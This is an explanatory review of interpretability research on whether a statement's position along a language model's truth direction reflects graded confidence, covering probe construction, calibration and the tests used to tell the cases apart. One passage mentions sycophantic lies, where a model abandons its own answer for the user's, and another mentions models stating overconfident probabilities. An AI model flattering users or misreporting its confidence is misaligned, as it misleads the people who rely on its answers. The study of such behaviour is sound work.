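# Whether position along a truth direction in a language model encodes graded confidence

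## Truth directions and what a position on one could mean

A truth direction is a line in a language model's internal activity along which true and false statements separate. Researchers find one by giving the model statements known to be true or false, recording the numbers it computes while processing them, and looking for a direction that separates the two groups. In many settings this sorts statements well, but the meaning of a statement's exact position along the line is much less clear. Position may reflect confidence, with statements the model is very sure of far toward the true end and doubtful ones nearer the middle. Or the line may encode only true or false, and the remaining differences in position may have nothing to do with confidence.

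### Activations, layers and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of stages called layers. At each layer, the model moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then runs each token's vector through a small neural network (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). After the last layer, it produces a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, work mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its internals) with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

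"The city of Riga is in Latvia." is a true sentence used as an example in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025). Changing one word gives the false sentence "The city of Riga is in Estonia." Researchers usually read the activation at the full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence and the token is the same in both cases.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured how well true and false statements separate with and without a final full stop. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the full stop, AUROC was 0.5 before the first layer, as it should be. Without it, the average over six small models was already 0.534, because the two differing words leaked into the measurement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad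 object to using the full stop because a signal that arises at a word such as "Latvia" is not guaranteed to survive to the end of the sentence.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the text, here whether it is true. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, without using the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

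### From a direction to a truth score

The simplest recipe for the weights comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. Average the activations of all the true statements in a dataset, average those of all the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the true average, μ⁻ the false average, and θ the mass-mean direction, an arrow from the middle of the false statements to the middle of the true ones. The position of an activation x is its signed projection onto that arrow, measured from a zero point m:

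position = θ · (x − m)

A strict projection would also divide by the length of θ, which changes the units but not the order of the statements. Marks and Tegmark subtract the average of the whole dataset, which makes that average the zero point. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) puts zero halfway between the projected averages of the two classes. The two zero points are the same when the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements.

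The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then turns the position z into a truth score between 0 and 1. A position of zero gives 0.5.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with μ⁺ = (1, 0.5) and μ⁻ = (−1, −0.5). Then θ = (2, 1) and the zero point is the origin. If the Latvia sentence has the activation (0.9, 0.4), its position is 2.2 and its truth score is 0.90. If the Estonia sentence has the activation (−0.8, −0.7), its position is −2.3 and its score is 0.09. A sentence about an obscure village, with the activation (0.3, −0.5), has position 0.1 and score 0.52. So far, that score is only a position passed through a formula, though it looks like a probability. Doubling θ would raise the Latvia score from 0.90 to 0.99 without any change in the model.

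Other probes choose θ differently. Logistic regression, the most common alternative, adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels, which can tilt the direction to cancel out another feature that overlaps with truth. Marks and Tegmark leave θ as it is and correct for the overlap only when they test on the same kind of data they trained on.

### Where the idea came from, and how consistent the directions are

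Collin Burns and colleagues gave the idea much of its present form in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method writes a question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and searches without labels for a direction along which the two are opposites. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on labelled statements and reached high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then added sentences containing "not", and they report that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

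Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner data and harder tests of transfer. They trained probes on sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. Accuracy stayed above 95% in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. Wording is unlikely to explain this, because in a later check in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that saw only the words of the same comparisons scored 0.49 on the Spanish sentences, against 0.97 for the published probes. In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler added that one line is not enough to represent truth in both affirmative and negated sentences. They describe a plane instead, with a general truth direction and another that depends on whether the sentence contains a "not".

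Later work has mostly found limits. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though success only required an AUROC above 0.5. Probes on a model with random weights reached an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 for the trained model, so the separation is not an artifact of the probes.

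Poulis and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the layer in models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe with near-perfect results on affirmative city statements ranked the negated ones almost exactly backwards. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement also rotated the truth direction, in places by nearly 90 degrees. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes on a 70-billion-parameter model transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. The same probes performed close to chance on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer for the user's. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, which suggests that general and narrow truth directions coexist.

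In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The same is true of a claim about position, so the Riga sentence has no definite position until someone has specified the line it is measured along.

### Why the middle of the line has no label

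Marks and Tegmark picked statements that are "simple, uncontroversial, and unambiguous", and that their models very probably understand. This suited their aim of finding out whether truth has a direction at all, but it means that every training example is as close as possible to one extreme or the other. The averages of the true and false statements determine the direction, and the labels determine which end is which, but nothing determines what the positions in between mean.

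Suppose a model is about 70% confident in a statement. Because no training example was labeled "70%", probes that score the statement 0.5, 0.7 or 0.99 could all fit the training data equally well. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that using the logistic function to map a distance into the range from 0 to 1 does not make it a calibrated probability. A score of 0.5 might mean that the model is unsure, or that the probe is too weak to detect the confidence of a model that is certain.

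Calibrating the scores would not by itself show that they measure the model's confidence. A researcher could adjust them until 70 of every 100 statements that score 0.7 are true. The 0.7 would then match how often the researcher's statements are true, but the model could still be certain of all 100 and wrong about 30.

Another weakness of the labels is that they record what is true in the world, not what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, and the training procedure labels it false even when the model has never encountered Bissau and has no basis for treating the statement as true or false.

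### Four readings and what each predicts

Suppose a researcher collects a few hundred statements that a model gives even odds of being true. The main interpretations of position along a truth direction make different predictions about where these statements lie.

| Reading | One such statement | Many such statements | What should move them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position is graded confidence | Lands near the zero point | One peak in the middle | Anything that makes the model more or less sure |
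| Position is a verdict | Lands near one end | Two peaks, few between | Only what tips the verdict |
| Position tracks something else, such as familiarity | Lands wherever its familiarity puts it | Spread follows familiarity | Better-known names, with confidence held fixed |
| Uncertainty lies off the line | No fixed place | Spread unrelated to confidence | Nothing about confidence as such |

The average position of a group of statements cannot distinguish the graded reading from the verdict reading. Fifty statements at the true end and fifty at the false end have the same mean as a hundred in the middle, so an average near zero fits either reading, and one has to look at the whole distribution. The two readings are also partly compatible. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) starts from the Lockean thesis, the philosophical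 view that believing a claim amounts to giving it a probability above some threshold. On that view, a verdict is the result of applying a threshold to a degree of confidence, so a model could hold degrees of confidence somewhere and still show only verdicts at the layer being probed.

There is some evidence that position along a direction can carry graded information. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each question 50 times and recorded the fraction of answers that were right. Position along one direction in the model's activations correlated with that fraction at 0.80. But they trained the probe to predict the fraction, so intermediate positions were fitted to intermediate fractions. The direction also concerns an answer the model is about to give, not a statement it has just read. The result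 therefore shows that the activations contain graded information, but leaves open whether the mass-mean direction carries it.

On the "something else" reading, the direction could track any of the many properties that go along with truth on easy statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" (Beijing goes with China) and "commonly believed", and they say that their data cannot separate truth from the latter. They also tested whether the direction measures only how probable the text is. Probability and truth are negatively correlated (−0.63) for negated city sentences. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind. Text probability alone is therefore a poor explanation, but familiarity and the length of the activation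 vector are harder to rule out.

On the last reading, the model represents its doubt separately from the truth direction. Miao and Ungar found something similar for the confidence that models express in words. Its direction was almost at right angles to the one for accuracy, with a cosine below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report a separate signal for statements the model has no grounds to judge. They add that a single axis assumes that support for a claim and support for its negation always sum to one, so it can't represent having little support for either.

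Vicidomini's results weakly support the same conclusion. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the single axis reached an AUROC of 0.938 on well-known facts, against 0.989 for a probe that used every dimension. On a set of facts of which the model could complete only 32%, the figures were 0.792 and 0.854. The gap grew only slightly, from 0.051 to 0.062.

### Confidence, degree of truth and chance

Even if position along a truth direction is graded, a middle position can be misread, because it could reflect a degree of truth or a degree of belief. *Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (2013) distinguishes the two. Degrees of truth apply to vague claims, which can be more or less true, while degrees of belief measure how sure someone is of a claim that is simply true or false. For example, someone who has just measured a man at 178 cm may have no doubt about his height and still consider "A man of 178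 cm is tall" only half-true.

Confidence and degrees of truth also combine differently. If a coin has already landed under a cup, "it is heads" and "it is tails" each deserve a confidence of 0.5, but "it is heads and it is tails" deserves 0, while "it is heads and it is heads" deserves 0.5. Confidence in a conjunction therefore can't be calculated from confidence in its parts alone. Degrees of truth can follow a fixed rule, such as that a conjunction is as true as its least true part, in which case two half-true statements always form a half-true conjunction. Many ordinary sentences are both uncertain and vague. *An Introduction to Fuzzy & Annotated Semantic Web Languages* (2018) gives the example "there will be heavy rain tomorrow", which is uncertain because tomorrow hasn't happened yet and vague because "heavy" has no exact threshold.

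Chance is also distinct from confidence, because it is a property of the event and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the claim that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. The number is either even or odd, so no chance is involved, but a sensible reader would be no more than half sure of the claim. The sentence "a fair coin has a one-in-two chance of landing heads" is about chance, yet it deserves full confidence. If position encodes graded confidence, the claim about the stars should fall in the middle of the direction and the sentence about the coin at the true end.

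Confidence also has more than one aspect, and a position along a truth direction could represent at most one of them. Dies and colleagues distinguish the strength of a belief from its stability, meaning how well it holds up alongside other statements the model does not reject. A model may believe "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable. Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, strength accounted for a median of 39% to 47% of the variation in stability, depending on the subject.

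### Why philosophers want degrees as well as labels

*Are language models rational?* (2024) observes that a model's own probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief. They therefore don't remove the need for a separate measure of confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence in claims, which philosophers call credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They warn that current methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them.

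Herrmann and Levinstein ask what an internal representation would have to do to count as a belief. Their four standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser extent. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad read these standards as requiring a probe to give values that express uncertainty along with its labels. Herrmann and Levinstein's paper is a little more permissive, since it fits the test to whatever attitude the model turns out to have, whether on/off belief or credence. Still, much of the theory it draws on treats belief as a matter of degree, and for some claims, like the one about the stars, a label alone is bound to mislead.

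For credences, accuracy means doing well on a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score only when they report their actual credence. Under the Brier score, their example, a forecaster who reports credence x is paid 1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure can expect 0.79 by reporting 0.7, 0.75 by reporting 0.5, and 0.70 by reporting full certainty. Money doesn't give a language model an incentive to report honestly, which is part of the reason they propose looking inside it, but the same rule can be used to grade a probe's truth scores.

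Coherence, for credences, means obeying the laws of probability. The scores of a statement and its negation should sum to one, and "Riga is in Latvia and Oslo is in Norway" should never score higher than either half. Uniformity requires the same decoding to work across subjects, so a score of 0.7 would have to represent the same confidence about cities as about medicines. A good classifier can most easily fail the standard of use, which requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output. If position is a credence, moving it partway along the line should change the model's output by a corresponding amount, whether or not it crosses the middle.

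## How a probe's construction shapes the spread of its scores

A probe's construction can by itself make truth scores pile up near 0 and 1 or spread smoothly between them. Researchers choose the weights, the zero point, the layer and the training statements, and these choices change how many statements get a middling score without any change to the model. The spread of scores alone therefore doesn't show whether the model has degrees of confidence or only classifies statements as true or false.

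### From two bell curves to a probability

Suppose the positions of true statements form a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and variance σ², and the positions of false statements form another with mean −μ and the same variance. If the dataset has equal numbers of both, the odds that a statement at position s is true are the height of the true curve at s divided by the height of the false one:

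odds = exp(−(s − μ)² / 2σ²) / exp(−(s + μ)² / 2σ²)

Taking the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction, and the squared terms cancel:

log-odds = [(s + μ)² − (s − μ)²] / 2σ² = 2μs / σ²

The logistic function converts log-odds into a probability. With means of +2 and −2 and a variance of 1, the log-odds are 4s, so a statement at s = 0.5 has log-odds of 2 and a score of 0.88. Doubling the weights gives 8s, which raises the same statement's score to 0.98. This changes the apparent confidence but not the order of the statements, the accuracy or the AUROC.

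In this example, only about 7% of statements score between 0.1 and 0.9. If the two means are at +0.5 and −0.5 instead, the log-odds are simply s, and about 95% of statements score in that range. The scores form two sharp peaks in the first case and a broad hump in the second. We made no assumption about the model's confidence in either calculation. The model could be certain about every statement in both cases, and the scatter could come from differences in topic and wording.

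The logistic function can create peaks that the positions lack. Suppose the positions form a single bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and pass straight through the function. In a ten-bin histogram of the scores, the two bins next to 0.5 each hold about 16% of the statements, and the two end bins each hold 1.4%. Doubling the weights changes these shares to 8% and 14%, so the scores have two peaks although the positions still have one. For a bell curve centered on zero, the scores have two peaks whenever the standard deviation going into the logistic function is above about 1.4.

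### Whose probability the score is

The 0.88 in the example is an observer's probability, not necessarily the model's. Someone who knows where true and false statements usually fall, and learns only that a new statement is at 0.5, should be 88% sure that it is true.

A statement's score also depends on the mix of true and false statements in the dataset. If only one statement in ten is true, the observer has to add log(1/9), or about −2.2, to the log-odds, which lowers the score of the statement at 0.5 from 0.88 to 0.45. The researcher has only added more false statements to the dataset, so the activation and the model's confidence have not changed.

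The probe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) is well calibrated. It predicts whether a model's forecasts are correct, and its scores rank those forecasts about as well as the model's stated probabilities do, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756. But the stated probabilities are too high. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44%. The expected calibration error, the average gap between score and accuracy across bins, was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities.

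The paper concludes that the probe recovers a well-calibrated confidence that the model's own statements distort. That may be right, but a well-calibrated score need not measure the model's own confidence. The probe's calibration error also rose to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, a source outside its training data. This was still lower than the error of the model's stated confidence on those questions (0.178), but an observer's estimate also tends to become less well calibrated when the mix of cases changes.

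### Logistic regression and the size of the weights

Logistic regression adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. For a true statement whose position is z, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). The earlier Latvia sentence had a position of 2.2, which gives a loss of 0.105. Doubling the weights raises the position to 4.4 and cuts the loss to 0.012.

When true and false statements overlap, this growth has a limit, because larger weights also increase the loss on misclassified statements. In the two-curve example with means at ±2, the loss is lowest when the log-odds are 4s. But if some direction separates the training statements perfectly, every increase in the weights lowers the loss, so the weights would grow forever and the scores would approach 0 and 1.

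Probes often separate their training statements perfectly because activations have so many dimensions. Marks and Tegmark's set of negated Spanish sentences has 354 statements, while one activation in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers. With more dimensions than statements, some direction will almost always separate the statements labeled true from those labeled false, even if the labels are random. Extreme scores on the training statements are therefore uninformative, and only testing the probe on other statements can show whether the direction captures a real pattern.

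Researchers usually limit the weights by adding a penalty to the loss. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard version, which adds (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To see the penalty's effect, suppose that half the statements in a dataset are at +2 and half are at −2, and that the probe has a single weight.

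| Penalty λ | Best weight | Score of a true statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | 3.22 | 0.998 |
| 0 | Grows without limit | Approaches 1 |

All the rows describe the same statements and the same model, and accuracy is 100% in each. Someone who saw only the scores might call the model unsure in the top row and certain in the third. In practice, researchers choose λ for reasons other than its effect on the spread. Azizian and colleagues use cross-validation, testing candidate values on held-out parts of the training data. Miao and Ungar try a wide range and keep the value that does best on validation data.

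The training targets also affect the spread of scores. Miao and Ungar's probe for the share of right answers uses ridge regression, which fits numbers directly and has the same kind of penalty. They also train such probes on whether a single answer was right or wrong, where an output of 0.6 is an error for every training example. A smooth spread of scores is therefore much less surprising from a probe trained on shares than from one trained on single answers.

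### The mass-mean probe and the units of activations

The mass-mean probe does not minimize a loss, so its weights cannot grow during training. Their size is the distance between the average true activation and the average false one. If zero is halfway between the averages, the average true statement has a position of ‖θ‖²/2. In the earlier example with θ = (2, 1), that is 2.5, which gives a score of 0.92. This score depends only on the distance between the averages, not on how widely the activations scatter around them.

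Ignoring the scatter can make the scores too extreme. Suppose the means are at ±2 as before but the variance is 4. The correct log-odds are then s, and a statement at 0.5 should score 0.62. The mass-mean probe still calculates 4s and gives the statement 0.88. The corrected probe multiplies by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary within each group. For Gaussian groups with equal covariance and equal numbers, this correction produces exactly the log-odds derived above.

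Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction as the corrected probe in this setting, but only "up to scaling". Their proof fixes the weight vector's length at 1, so it doesn't determine how extreme the scores should be. On new datasets, where they use the uncorrected probe, its output may not even be an observer's probability, although it can classify statements well.

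The uncorrected score also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubled, the means and the weights would double too, so the input to the logistic function would quadruple and a score of 0.88 would become 0.9997. The corrected score would not change. This dependence on scale matters when comparing layers, because their activation norms can differ.

Bao and colleagues compared four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B and found that their calibration differed on question-answering tasks. The best results came from a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the two groups. It does not produce probabilities, so they added Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with its own slope and offset to the labels. This slope, fitted separately from the probe, controls how extreme the scores are.

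The other probes sometimes became more accurate but worse calibrated. This happened with logistic regression on two sets of questions when Bao and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt. They suspect that the probes were overconfident. That overconfidence would come from the probes themselves, since they all used the same activations.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), Burns and colleagues' method of comparing the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question, builds a preference for extreme scores into its training. It first rescales the "Yes" activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and does the same separately for the "No" activations, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is present. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the scores of the two versions, the loss for the pair is:

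loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the scores add up to one. A probe that gave scores of 0.5 and 0.5 for every question would satisfy it but be useless, so the second term penalizes such scores. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) call this term the "confidence-loss" in *Truth-value judgment in language models*.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term |
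|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |

If a model were 70% sure of "Yes", scores of 0.7 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No" would describe it best. But training pushes the scores toward values like 0.99 and 0.01, because the confidence term in the CCS loss is 900 times smaller there. When a CCS probe's scores have two peaks, this term is enough to explain them.

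Schouten and colleagues also conclude that the length of a linear CCS probe's weight vector is the only thing that influences how confident its scores are. Consistency cannot determine this length, because a pair's scores add up to one whenever the two positions are equal and opposite, and the positions stay equal and opposite if the weight vector is multiplied by any number. The researchers propose a variant of CCS that searches for a direction in which each "Yes" activation mirrors its "No" partner, using a loss that contains no probabilities. They report that it behaves and performs much like CCS, which suggests that the extreme scores are not needed for finding the direction.

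Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, found a case where extreme scores were misleading. They trained CCS probes on UnifiedQA T5-Large, an older question-answering model with under a billion parameters, an encoder that processes the question and a decoder that generates the answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the probe's scores were more extreme on the encoder than on the decoder, but its accuracy was 0.523 on the encoder, close to chance, and 0.978 on the decoder.

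The encoder did contain usable information, because a probe trained with labels reached 0.888 on the same activations. The CCS probes repeatedly converged on a different direction, with an average cosine of 0.81 between their directions but only 0.09 with that of the labelled probe. On the decoder, the corresponding cosines were 0.99 and 0.86. Extreme scores are therefore not evidence that a probe tracks truth, and neither is getting the same direction in repeated training runs.

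Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating CCS scores as probabilities, because the method's final decision depends only on whether the "Yes" version lies further along the direction than the "No" version. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to the same decision as 0.99 and 0.01, so a CCS probe can classify well even when nearly all its scores are close to 0.5. They also tried a loss that fixes the weight vector at length 1. Its average accuracy was 0.756, compared with 0.711 for CCS, but they used labels to tune one of its settings.

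A later variant shows how much the spread depends on the balance between loss terms. In *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024) combine a term that favors scores near 0.5 with one that favors scores near 0 and 1. All scores collapse to 0.5 if the second term is removed, and go to 0 or 1 if the first is removed. They tuned the shape of both terms for performance and gave the second ten times the weight of the first.

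Two further steps in their method affect the spread of the scores. The probe's last layer limits raw scores to between about 0.12 and 0.88. They stretch this range to 0 to 1, which they note does not affect the predictions. They also train several probes and keep the one whose scores have the largest total distance from 0.5. Selecting the probe this way makes its scores unusable as evidence about whether the model's confidence is graded, though it may be a sensible way to choose a classifier for product reviews and legal documents, which was their purpose.

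### Choosing a zero point and a unit

A middle position is one near zero, so its meaning depends on where the researcher puts zero. Subtracting the dataset's average, as Marks and Tegmark do, works when half the statements are true. If 90% are true, and true statements average +2 while false ones average −2, the dataset's average is 1.6. Subtracting it moves a statement at +1, on the true side, to −0.6, where it counts as false.

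Centring causes a worse problem for statements the model may be unsure about. If a researcher subtracts the average activation of these statements from each one, their mean position along the truth direction becomes zero whatever the model represents. A mean of zero is therefore evidence about the model only if these statements share a zero point with statements whose truth value is known.

A zero point set on one kind of material can also be wrong for another. Bao and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements and used it to check Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. About 55% of the answers were right, but the probe scored 80% of them above 0.5. Of the answers above 0.5, 64% were right, compared with about 20% of the rest. The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones, but its zero point was probably too low for this material.

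Azizian and colleagues measured the same problem across seven tasks, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, mainly in a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained probes on six tasks and applied them to the seventh with the default threshold. On average, the probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers, and the 80th percentile was 69%. A stricter method of setting thresholds reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right answers. The probes scored answers the model generated rather than statements it read, so the numbers may not apply to ordinary truth directions.

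They also found that the directions for different tasks were often nearly perpendicular, with most cosines below 0.5. Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosines can exaggerate such differences, because activations vary along relatively few directions and two probes can differ in thousands of dimensions where almost nothing varies. They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance of the test data, which makes it equal to the correlation between the two probes' positions for the same statements. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two directions can be far apart in angle and still put statements in nearly the same order, though they may not share a zero point.

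The layer a probe reads from affects both its direction and the spread of its scores. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false city statements are opposite for affirmative and negated statements in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and the same later still. Bao and colleagues choose the layer where the variance between true and false statements is largest relative to the variance within each group. In the two-curve example this ratio is μ²/σ², and the combined positions have two peaks only when it is above 1. This is a reasonable way to find the best layer for classification, but it favors layers where the two groups are furthest apart, so a layer with a more graded signal could have a lower ratio and be left out of the study.

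A score can therefore be called intermediate only relative to a reference set of true and false statements with the same form and subject, scored at the same layer of the same model. Even then, its position can be measured in at least two sensible units. In the original example, a statement at 0.5 is 62.5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. It is also 1.5 standard deviations below the average true statement, which is unremarkable. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the statement would still be 62.5% of the way along, but it would be 15 standard deviations below the average true statement and would clearly belong to neither group.

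### What a group average hides

A mean position near zero can come from statements in the middle, an even split between the two ends, or a single wide peak.

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Share between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow peak at 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 68% |
| 50 statements around +2 and 50 around −2 | 0 | 2.2 | 16% |
| One wide peak at 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 35% |

The first two groups match the graded and verdict readings described earlier. The wide peak could come from a model that leans one way or the other by varying amounts. The last two groups have the same mean and standard deviation, so reporting both numbers does not distinguish them.

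Averaging can also make a single statement look uncertain. Some researchers average a statement's position over several wordings to reduce noise. If its position is +2 for five wordings and −2 for five others, the average is 0, even though the model never represented the statement as uncertain. Researchers therefore need to examine the positions before averaging them, with one point for each combination of statement and wording.

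### What a score of 0.5 can mean

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise the possibility that a score of 0.5 reflects an uninformative probe rather than uncertainty in the model. Such a probe can easily produce these scores. A randomly chosen direction would give both true and false statements positions around zero. If the probe's weights were also small, all the scores would be near 0.5, including those for statements about which the model has little uncertainty.

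*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that helps with part of this problem. An ordinary probe is a single classifier, whereas a GPP is a probability distribution over classifiers, based on the training examples. Each classifier scores a new item, and the spread of these scores shows how much relevant training data the probe has. If similar training examples had mixed labels, most of the classifiers give scores around 0.5. If the item is unlike any training example, some give scores near 0 and others near 1, though the average is still 0.5.

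In one test of the method on images, a probe used an image model's activations to judge whether a picture showed a rabbit. After one example of a rabbit, it gave a new rabbit picture a probability of 0.96. After a dog was added as a counterexample, the probability fell to 0.60. The image model was the same throughout, so the change came from the examples the observer had supplied. The researcher also chooses a setting that determines whether scores far from the training examples cluster around 0.5, spread evenly, or gather at 0 and 1.

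The method can identify a probe that has too little data, but it cannot show that the model is unsure. Mixed labels around a position mean only that true and false statements both occur there. The model might be uncertain about them, or it might be certain and often wrong.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use conformal prediction for a similar purpose. It replaces the score with a set of possible labels, built to contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A set containing both "true" and "false" indicates that the statement could be either, while an empty set indicates that it is too unlike the statements used for calibration. A single score of 0.5 doesn't distinguish these cases. But the guarantee concerns the labels the researcher supplied, so it too describes how well an observer can predict those labels.

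### Plots and tests that separate the cases

The most useful plot is a histogram with one entry per statement. It should show positions instead of truth scores, because the logistic function can split one peak into two. It should also show known true and known false statements from the reference set on the same axis. Four outcomes are then fairly easy to recognize.

| Explanation | Known statements | Statements the model may be unsure of |
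|---|---|---|
| Position is graded and the model is unsure | Two separate peaks | One peak between them |
| Position is a verdict | Two separate peaks | Two peaks in about the same places |
| The probe is uninformative | One shared peak | The same peak |
| The zero point is wrong | Two peaks that are not on either side of zero | Cannot be judged until zero is moved |

When the histogram is unclear, a mixture fit can test whether one bell curve or a combination of two better describes the positions, with a penalty for the second curve's extra parameters. A better fit with two curves does not prove that there are two peaks. Two bell curves of equal size and spread form a single peak when their means are less than two standard deviations apart, and a lopsided single group can also favor two curves. The locations of the fitted curves are more informative, and they support the verdict reading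 if they match the peaks of the known true and false statements.

The dip test checks more directly for more than one peak, and it does not assume bell curves. It finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves, which give the share of statements at or below each position. The gap is near 0 for data with one peak and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the statements are at one point and half at another. With only a few dozen statements, the test can easily miss two real peaks, so finding no second peak is weak evidence for a graded signal. Like the histogram, the test should use positions rather than probabilities, because the logistic function can turn one peak into two.

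Two genuine peaks may still reflect something other than truth. When Marks and Tegmark read activations at the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, the statements sometimes clustered mainly by that word, with all those ending in "China" in one cluster, for example. Labeling each statement in the histogram by its wording, its topic and whether it contains "not" would reveal such peaks. Even a single peak in the middle does not establish whether position follows confidence within the true statements and within the false ones. Testing that requires an independent measure of the model's confidence.

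## Where half-true, vague and merely plausible claims fall

A statement can fall between plain truth and plain falsehood even when a model knows a good deal about its subject. It may be merely plausible, only partly true, or hedged with a word like "probably". Statements about more and less plausible events do seem to occupy graded positions, but along directions that are probably not truth directions. Direct tests on half-true, vague and hedged claims are missing or weak.

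### Events of differing plausibility

If position along the truth direction encodes graded confidence, claims about events the model has no record of should be ordered by how likely the events are. "My friend chilled a drink using ice" should fall nearer the true end than the same sentence with "snow", and the version with "fire" should fall near the false end.

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, and chilling it with snow is improbable. Chilling it with fire is impossible because it breaks a law of nature, and chilling it "using yesterday" is inconceivable because it makes no sense in any world. The sentences come in minimal pairs that differ in little except category, and the four categories are about equally frequent in ordinary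 text.

For each pair of categories, the researchers run both sentences of every minimal pair through the model and take the activations r₊ and r₋ at the full stop. They subtract one from the other and average the differences:

v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

A modal difference vector is the average activation for one category minus the average for the other, which is the mass-mean method with different labels. A new pair is classified by comparing how far each sentence projects along the vector. This comparison needs no zero point, so high accuracy shows that the order within pairs is right, but not that any sentence lies in the middle.

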